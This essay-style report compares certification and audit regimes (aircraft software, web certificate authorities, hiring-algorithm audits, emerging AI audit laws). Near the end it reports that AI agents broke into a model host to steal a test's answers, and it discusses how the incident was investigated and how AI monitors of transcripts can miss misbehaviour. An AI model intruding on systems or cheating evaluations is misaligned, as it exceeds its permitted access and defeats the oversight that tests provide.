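Defenders of both laws point out that the methods are new. One auditor in New York compared Local Law 144 to the first pancake, which comes out badly but makes the next ones better. They are partly right. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* blames a lack of clear guidance and shared expectations, and notes that most of the firms gained their experience in financial and sustainability auditing. Practice may improve as regulators publish benchmarks. But inexperience does not explain why auditors declined to examine algorithms they had a legal right to examine.

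A Commission official was more positive about the first round, saying that the audits were largely a success and that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). The Commission has an interest in saying so, but companies do often fix problems before anyone publishes them, and outsiders would not see those repairs.

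A public record can be useful even when its conclusions are weak. We now know that Facebook interprets "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours, and that a user can break the rules on illegal content six times in a year before Facebook considers this "frequent". Regulators and critics can challenge those definitions, which the company had kept private. New York's audits likewise gave Gerchick and colleagues the numbers to show how much the missing data mattered.

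New York had no central register of the audits, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours finding them. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

Compulsory audits may also change what firms do before any audit takes place. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York because of the law. This would have helped applicants if the people who replaced the software were less biased than it was, but nobody measured that.

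### What a compulsory scheme has to settle

Compulsory audits solve the problem of attracting applicants only if the law makes clear who is covered. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that produces a score or ranking of job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. I would also require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. Filing neither would then be a breach, and a regulator could investigate a false statement.

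The same choice arises for AI models. If a law covers only models with "dangerous capabilities", the developer that runs the tests will in practice decide whether its model is covered. The number of users or the computing power used in training is a cruder measure of danger, but it is harder to dispute.

The law also has to specify what happens after a bad result. Illinois took a more direct approach than New York: since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Regulators still need evidence to enforce a ban, and audits could supply it if the regulator received every report, including those the employer would prefer not to publish.

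Auditors need both a right to access and a duty to use it. For hiring tools, that means putting obligations on the vendor as well as the employer. For platforms, it means requiring auditors to run a minimum set of tests directly on the algorithms and to report the results even when an investigation is open. The auditor could state the facts and leave the legal conclusion to the regulator.

Finally, a firm should not be able to escape an audit's critical findings by changing auditors. If the regulator does not assign auditors itself, it can require the departing auditor to explain unresolved findings to its successor, and require the successor to test each one again. Under that rule, BDO would have had to examine the risk assessments that FTI found inadequate, whether or not the Commission was still investigating them.

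## Handling changes and withdrawing trust: aircraft software and web certificate authorities

An assessor examines one version of a product, but developers keep changing the software after it passes. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, a product that gets 20 updates after certification has an 18% chance of acquiring at least one. Small changes can also have large effects. In the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers let an automatic function move part of the tail about four times as far as they had first planned, and the function later caused two crashes.

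A scheme owner can limit which changes a developer may make without further approval, as the FDA does when it approves change plans in advance. It can also re-examine the product, more thoroughly for larger changes, monitor it in use, let the certificate expire, or withdraw the certificate. Aviation regulators put most of their effort into examining a design before it enters service. Browser makers rely more on public records and on their power to stop trusting a certifier within months.

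### What aircraft software has to pass

Aviation regulators approve software as part of the whole aircraft design, by issuing a type certificate. Most manufacturers show that their software is good enough by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts this method if the developer meets every objective for the software's level (*AC 20-115D*, 2017). The European regulator, EASA, gives closely matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

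The level depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft. A separate safety assessment sets it before anyone applies the standard, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every outcome of each decision, and each condition's own effect on the decision |
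| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program should push the aircraft's nose down only if the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At level A, a developer can test this decision with four cases. In the first, all three conditions are true and the program should act. In each of the others, one condition is false and the program should do nothing. The coverage rule for level B requires only two cases, one for each outcome, so a faulty check on the flaps is more likely to be missed. For 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, someone other than the author must check the work, though that person may have the same employer.

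Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a program for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so they accept evidence of disciplined development instead. The FDA's Pre-Cert similarly assumed that disciplined development produces reliable software, but the aviation software standard, DO-178C, requires the evidence for each program separately.

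The tests compare the program with its requirements. If the angle-of-attack sensor is broken and reads too high, a program that passed all four cases will still push the nose down. Somebody has to catch that danger in the safety assessment, and Boeing and the FAA failed to do so.

### How much of the safety record is due to certification

Airliners are extremely safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, gives a five-year world average of one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years. The panel's chairman said certification had played a major role in this safety record.

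It is hard to tell how much certification has contributed to airline safety, because there are no uncertified airliners to compare. Pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance have improved too. Regulators also keep looking for faults after they approve an aircraft, and some of the credit that people give to certification belongs to this monitoring. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, describes how US airlines and repair stations must report serious defects to the FAA, which looks for patterns and can order every operator to inspect or repair a part. These orders, called airworthiness directives, are the FAA's usual response to a bad design, because type certificates normally last indefinitely and the FAA rarely revokes one.

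### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in March 2017 as a changed version. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026), the Changed Product Rule requires a change and the areas it affects to meet the latest requirements, with some exceptions. Manufacturers do not have to show again that the unaffected parts comply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects.

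The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added a function called MCAS that automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

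MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and could activate repeatedly. Boeing had used a safer version on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, made one movement per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the controls.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update its certification plans and preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed version. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing cited this test result in internal documents from 2015 but never gave it to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to.

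### What the reviewers saw

The FAA lets selected Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. These delegated reviewers knew more about MCAS than the FAA did. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact", and a delegated reviewer agreed. In December 2015 a delegated reviewer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016 an engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague thought it was not. Boeing employees raised both of the design's main weaknesses before certification, but nobody with the power to stop the project acted on them.

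The FAA kept the authority to approve the stabiliser's safety assessment in 2015, when MCAS was still the weaker version. It delegated that authority to Boeing in December 2016, nine months after the MCAS redesign. By then it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people.

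Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded MCAS many times and that FAA staff had watched it work in test flights. This is compatible with the panel's finding that the information reached disconnected groups in fragments. An FAA official let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing about the redesign, which Boeing's managers had approved that morning.

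The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Its members were judging after the crashes, when the dangers were easier to see. But the questions that Boeing's own staff asked in 2015 and 2016 suggest that an FAA engineer with the full description could have asked them too.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The MAX is therefore a case of means-ends decoupling, in which people follow a process but it doesn't achieve its purpose. The crashes killed 346 people. A certifier can guard against this kind of failure by making delegation and hazard ratings lapse whenever the design changes, so that someone has to decide on them again.

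### Grounding, repair and reform

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, but it let the aircraft keep flying. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after other regulators had done so.

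The grounding lasted 20 months, and Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. The FAA's summary of its review (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The corrected MCAS compares two sensors, activates once per event and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back.

In December 2020 Congress made it illegal to put undue pressure on delegated reviewers and required large manufacturers to have a formal system for managing safety risks. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*, the law kept the delegated system but barred the FAA from delegating approval of novel features in critical components. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44702*, the FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating findings on a critical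 feature.

The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes other reforms. An applicant changing an airliner must now list every new system and planned change it knows of in one document at the start. Delegated reviewers can speak to FAA officials at any time, and boards of independent experts look for dangers that the project team may have missed. The list would have made it harder to present MCAS as a minor addition, but it would not have included the fatal redesign, which Boeing made years after the start. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposes requiring manufacturers to keep disclosing such information after their first application.

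Reform of the rule for changed aircraft has been slower. In July 2026, more than five years after Congress asked for reform, an advisory committee was still recommending definitions of a "substantial" change, which needs a new type certificate, and a "significant" one, which generally has to meet the latest requirements. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) contains 28 recommendations. Some delay is understandable, because foreign regulators use similar rules and every definition affects the cost of updating an aircraft. But manufacturers can meanwhile keep extending old designs under a rule that the MAX showed to be inadequate.

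Boeing has regained some of the trust it lost. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reported in July that the FAA had restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft after an eight-month review. This authority covers whether each aircraft matches the approved design, not whether the design is safe. In October the FAA certified the largest model, the 737 MAX 10, which Boeing (2026) said has an improved angle-of-attack system. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) noted that the approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. Some of the improvements are therefore reaching passengers eight years after the first crash.

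The FAA is also trying to make certification faster. In June 2026 it proposed new standards for airliners that would reduce the need for special conditions, the extra rules it writes for unusual designs. The FAA (2026) expects this to save money without making aircraft less safe. General rules that fit modern aircraft would be an improvement, but writing a special condition requires the FAA to study what is new about a design.

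### The firms that vouch for websites

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a digital certificate that links its name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser accepts the signature if the authority is on a list kept by the browser's maker, such as Google, Apple or Mozilla.

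Most authorities on the list can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority endangers everyone. To stay on the list, an authority must pass an outside audit every year. The authority hires and pays the auditor, as Common Criteria vendors do.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits when an intruder broke in during June 2011. The intruder obtained 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites, and up to 300,000 users in Iran may have been affected, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. An eavesdropper with the Google certificate could pose as Google and read a user's email. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but told neither the public nor the government. The attack became public in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's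 Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities Google used.

The browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September. *Operation Black Tulip*, a briefing from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticised DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately. The Dutch government's investigators published their full findings a year later in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but *CIO* reported that its firewall had many exceptions that allowed traffic between them. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* added that the intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates, and that some false certificates may never have been identified.

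Auditors had evidently missed or tolerated weak security. The industry responded with common minimum rules for issuing certificates, which took effect in 2012, and separate network security rules in 2013. Auditors now check both. Even with better audits, Google would not learn from them that a false certificate had been issued in its name, so its engineers designed a system to reveal such certificates.

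### How public logs catch errors

Under this system, Certificate Transparency, an authority has to disclose a certificate for a browser to accept it.

1. The authority sends the proposed certificate to several public logs run by different organisations.
2. Each log returns a signed, dated receipt, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate.
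4. The browser checks for receipts from at least two logs and refuses the certificate if they are missing.
5. Website owners and researchers search the logs. An owner who finds a certificate that nobody in the organisation ordered can demand its cancellation.

A log operator must not be able to delete an embarrassing entry later. The log therefore uses a hash function, *H*, to calculate each certificate's digital fingerprint. It joins the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains. For four certificates, the final fingerprint is

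*R* = *H*( *H*( *H*(*c*₁) ‖ *H*(*c*₂) ) ‖ *H*( *H*(*c*₃) ‖ *H*(*c*₄) ) )

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If anyone alters *c*₁, then *R* changes too, and observers who saved the signed value of *R* will notice. To prove that *c*₁ is in the log, the operator supplies only the missing fingerprint at each step. That takes two fingerprints for four certificates and about 30 for a billion, so checking is cheap even for a huge log.

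Chrome has required these receipts for all new certificates since 2018, and Apple and Mozilla have followed. Logging does not prevent false certificates, and it helps only if somebody checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring failed to flag them, and the company learned of them only in September 2025.

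### Removing Symantec and Entrust

Symantec was much harder to remove than DigiNotar, because it had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in early 2015. That September, Google found in the logs a certificate for its own domain that it had never requested. Symantec said that employees had created it as a test, and at first reported 23 such certificates. Google found more within minutes, and Symantec then admitted to thousands, most of them for unregistered domains.

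In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an outside researcher, found another batch of wrongly issued certificates in the logs. Google investigated and decided it could no longer trust the checks behind at least 30,000 certificates, many from partner firms that Symantec had not supervised properly. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only 127 were wrongly issued, but it was counting only proven errors. Google's approach of counting certificates with unreliable checks makes more sense for a certifier, because a sloppy check can still produce a correct certificate by luck.

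In 2017, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Chrome began rejecting the oldest ones in April 2018 and the rest that October. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which issued replacements to Symantec's customers.

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November but accept existing ones until they expired. There was no known attack on users, but Entrust had repeatedly issued certificates that broke the rules, been slow to cancel them, and failed to keep promises to improve. Chrome uses the dates in the log receipts to tell new certificates from existing ones, so an authority cannot escape the deadline by backdating a certificate.

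Browser makers have also shortened how long a mistake can do harm. Since March 2026 a new web certificate can last at most 200 days, down from 398, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. If a thief steals a website's key at a random point in a certificate's life and nobody notices, the certificate will remain valid for another 199 days on average under the old limit and about 24 under the 2029 one. Short lifetimes are practical for web certificates because computers can renew them automatically, whereas an aircraft maker could not repeat its safety assessment every 47 days.

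### Why withdrawal is rare elsewhere

Even on the web, withdrawing trust can disrupt organizations that rely on the certificates. In 2011 Microsoft delayed withdrawing trust from DigiNotar in the Netherlands at the request of the Dutch government, whose own websites used the company's certificates. In July 2024 DigiCert found an error in how it had checked some applicants and had to cancel about 83,000 certificates within a day. One customer, a healthcare payments firm, obtained a court order to delay the cancellation of its certificates.

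A website can usually switch to another authority in minutes, often for free, but an airline cannot easily replace its fleet, and Boeing has only one large competitor. The agencies that used Microsoft's GCC High had no easy replacement either. Common Criteria certificates also rarely seem to end because of a flaw. In those schemes, the certifier knows that withdrawal will hurt many people who did nothing wrong, so it looks for a milder remedy. Energy Star can disqualify products more freely because shoppers can buy another refrigerator.

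Browser makers also do not depend on fees from the authorities they judge. Their power carries risks, since Google runs a certificate authority and its decisions can ruin a competitor. Mozilla reduces the danger by discussing authorities' failures in public, where anyone can examine the evidence and the authority can reply, but no independent body hears appeals.

Public logs work well for web certificates because many mistakes are visible in the certificate itself. A public list of Boeing's software versions would have shown that MCAS had changed, but not that pilots would be unable to control it. Fast withdrawal is most useful when harm builds up gradually. If a flaw does damage at a steady rate, withdrawing the product after a week instead of a year prevents 98% of that year's damage. Withdrawal comes too late for people killed by the first failure, such as the 189 who died in the first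 737 MAX crash, so flaws that can kill at once have to be found by examination before the product is used.

Most schemes need some of each approach. A scheme's owner can make withdrawal easier in advance by setting short expiry dates for products that are cheap to re-test, and by planning to stop new sales before it cuts off existing users. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can go back to an earlier version within hours, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. A certifier should examine a downloadable model more thoroughly before release, because withdrawing the certificate later will not remove the copies.

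## Who certifies AI models, and what their certificates cover

None of the main AI assurance schemes in late 2026 certifies that a general-purpose model is safe. California will approve the people who audit AI, and the White House has persuaded six companies to promise outside audits of their safety controls. The European Union lets most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves. The certificates that developers can buy cover how a company manages its AI or how a particular product behaves in tests. Most of these schemes are too new to have a track record, but many of their rules resemble those of older schemes whose results we know.

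### California approves auditors, not models

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under SB 813, the state will designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register that AI auditors must join. California will therefore act as an accreditor, while private firms do the assessments. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) names Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, as the source of SB 813.

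The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements for IVOs and the rules for choosing and removing them. The deadline applies only to these rules, so the first IVO may be certified later, although *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a deadline for certifying IVOs. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider an applicant's ability to assess AI risks, its technical staff and how it handles conflicts of interest. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the criteria, so the firms that IVOs assess will have a say in who qualifies.

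A developer chooses and pays its IVO. The fee cannot depend on the result, but a disappointed developer can still hire a more lenient IVO next time. SB 813 gives IVOs no right to inspect a model or its safety records, so their access depends on the contract. IVOs must send the state a yearly report on their methods, funding and governance, but they need not say how many developers they assessed or what they found. The agency can suspend an IVO for reasons including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. The law does not require anyone to repeat an IVO's tests, so careless work could easily go unnoticed.

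The law defines a "covered AI audit" narrowly, as a check on the internal controls and processes a developer needs to comply with state law. Before a late amendment in August 2026, it was defined as a check on whether the system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. An IVO can still test a model directly if a client asks. But a covered audit now relies on the same unproven assumption as Pre-Cert, that good processes produce safe products.

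The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the audit firm EY, opposed the bill, objecting that applicants would need no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of their methods. That criticism is fair, though the agency could set such requirements itself. The alliance preferred that developers manage risks and assess their systems' impact themselves, which would leave nobody outside the company to check their work.

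### How the legal protection shrank

Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger reason to seek a certificate. Suppose a certified medical chatbot gives advice that injures a patient. Under the March 2025 draft, the certificate was an "affirmative defense", so the developer could defeat the patient's claim by proving the chatbot was certified at the time. A May 2025 revision weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the patient could try to disprove. A California Legislature analysis called the 2025 bill "a shield against liability".

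Either rule would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. The private certifiers would have written their own plans for reducing risk. The Attorney General was to approve the certifiers, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that he could not modify their plans. Developers with the riskiest products would have gained most from the protection, much as TRUSTe's privacy seal was most useful to websites that shoppers had reason to avoid.

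Lawmakers dropped the presumption in January 2026 and gave the Attorney General's role to a new state commission. By the summer, the plan was that the commission would also write minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards. Six days later, the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

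Under the final law, a developer's audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. The developer can cite the audit in court, and the patient can argue that it missed the danger. This is fairer to injured people than shielding the developer would be. The Business Software Alliance complained that the law does not make clear who identifies a standard, and that developers would feel pressure to buy audits as a legal precaution. That pressure could bring in firms that a purely voluntary scheme would miss. But developers that mainly want evidence for court have reason to choose the easiest audit that counts, so the agency should be strict about which standards it accepts.

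### A register that does not test auditors

From 1 January 2029, California will forbid anyone to sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering with the state. An auditor registers by supplying its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state agency does not have to check that the procedure works. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements. Some customers will probably mistake it for approval, even though the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

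The law forbids auditors to evaluate their own work, or to assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role in the audited work as an employee of the developer. The people doing an audit cannot seek a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final version lets them start negotiating as soon as the audit ends, so those who hope for a job there have a reason to be lenient.

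The most useful rule in AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any serious gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. According to ProPublica's source, two of Microsoft's assessors admitted such gaps to FedRAMP only in private. But AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the developer, so customers may never learn about the gaps.

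Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them. This avoids duplicate regulation, but the same profession's standards apply to SOC 2 reports, and accountants have warned about boilerplate in those. The agency can remove other auditors for violations after giving them a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. It relies on complaints to find violations, as New York City does with hiring algorithms. AB 1405 does protect auditors' employees who report misconduct, and they are often the only people who know that a firm skipped a test.

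### Illinois requires audits

Illinois has gone further than California. In July 2026 its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers of frontier models to commission an independent audit every year. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Act also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year. If auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy. EY's audit of Facebook had this problem because it relied on the company's own definitions of legal terms.

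Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license IVOs, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027.

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California laws, expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen was a leading firm, and the risk to its reputation did not stop it from approving false accounts.

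### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls and give an opinion on them, but this does not certify the model. A committee of the company's board should receive the reports.

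The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies for policing themselves, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company that ignores a critical audit has no approval to lose, although it would be breaking a public promise. The signatories had already taken or promised some of the steps in the accord.

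Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise with a superficial audit. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Anthropic, one of the signatories, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its management of AI. The objection is still right, because the accord would let a firm help design a developer's controls and then audit them, which AB 1405 forbids.

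Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord anticipates that lawmakers may eventually turn its steps into law, though they would first have to answer Desai's questions.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that in August the administration had reportedly finished another voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether a developer meets the framework's requirements.

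### Where Europe requires an outside assessor

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of most high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, assess their own products. The developer checks the system against the Act, signs a declaration that it complies, and adds the CE mark that appears on many European goods. The developer must also register the system in an EU database, but the test results normally stay private.

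Biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other physical traits, are the main exception. Their developers need an outside assessor, called a "notified body", unless they have fully applied the EU's official technical standards. When AI performs a safety function in a product that already needs outside inspection, such as a lift, the product's inspectors normally assess the AI too.

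National authorities approve the notified bodies, but the developer usually chooses and pays one. A notified body can ask for the training data and, if other evidence is not enough, for access to the model. An IVO in California will be in a much weaker position. A notified body's certificates for biometric systems last up to four years, and it can suspend or withdraw them. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the developer planned the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. The FDA's change plans for medical AI work similarly.

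The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A developer can also decide that its system is exempt, for example because it performs only a narrow task or prepares for a decision that people will make. Employers in New York City had similar freedom, and outsiders could not tell which of them had used it honestly.

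Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The makers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They do not receive a certificate. A voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to using independent evaluators unless they search and find nobody qualified.

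Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 such experts in June 2026. The developer does not choose the assessor, which removes the conflict of interest found in most of these schemes. But the Act does not require the Commission to examine every powerful model.

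### Certificates that developers can buy

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A developer chooses which parts of its business to include and hires a certification body, whose auditors interview staff and read policies, risk assessments and records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, and the certification body can suspend it if the developer leaves a serious problem unfixed. Customers can usually see the certificate and its scope but not the full audit report.

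ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit what a model may do. In principle, a developer could record that its model helps people write malicious software, put a manager in charge of that risk, decide to accept the risk and release the model. The auditor could then confirm that the company had followed its process. A certificate is therefore some evidence that a company knows who is responsible for its AI, but very weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

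AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from AIUC, a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA have announced a joint service that combines an AIUC-1 certificate with a SOC 2 report. The vendor pays, and assessors test the agent itself every quarter. A harmful change made at a random time would go untested for about six and a half weeks on average, compared with 26 weeks under annual testing. Even with quarterly tests, a vendor that updates its agent every week would release about 12 untested versions between rounds.

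Unlike most certificates, AIUC-1 is tied to insurance, which gives the insurer a financial reason to want strict assessments. If its assessors are too lenient, it loses money paying for an agent's failures. But this incentive applies only to losses that the policy covers, and the insurer can also protect itself by raising prices or excluding the worst risks.

Singapore's AI Verify is free software that a company can use to test its own AI. The government launched it in 2022 and made the code public in 2023. It includes technical tests, such as whether a system treats groups of people differently, and questions about the company's practices. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models. The company gets a report, not a certificate, and decides whether to show it to anyone. The published code makes it easier for a customer with access to the system to repeat the tests. It also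 lets developers practise on the tests, as health-record vendors could with published government test scripts.

### What METR's investigation cost

In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, as The Decoder reported. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. Its investigation is one of the best public examples of what a thorough outside assessment involves, although it did not lead to a certificate.

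METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. An assessor paying for ten such investigations a year would need about $4 million for computing alone, which few small audit firms could afford. The credits were probably less of a temptation than a fee, because METR could not keep them as profit, but OpenAI could have stopped the work by withdrawing them.

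Redwood Research, another organisation involved, reported that OpenAI supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually fast access to its models. OpenAI first planned two days on its premises, but it let the investigators return twice when the data proved insufficient. But the company chose the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

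According to Stan, the investigators also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Using AI makes sense when there is so much to read, but a model may miss misbehaviour that is common among models in its family. An investigator can reduce this risk by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the model classified as harmless. If 1% of those transcripts contain a serious problem, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The investigator could also use another company's model, if the developer is willing to share the transcripts with a competitor.

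METR has proposed that AI companies keep a record of such incidents and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Aviation regulators already learn from failures in a similar way. Outsiders could ask to investigate an AI incident only after the company disclosed it, so the proposal would work best with a legal duty to report.

### Proposals for a better system

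The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool were among the changes that made auditors in Gujarat far more honest. A common pool could also pay for computing, so auditors would not have to rely on free credits from the company they audit.

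The plan's main weakness is that developers could choose whether to pay. If six developers share the cost equally and two leave, the other four would each pay 50% more, which gives them a reason to leave as well. A developer that dislikes its assigned auditor could also drop out. Congress could prevent this by making the fee compulsory, or federal agencies could buy only models that had been through the clearinghouse.

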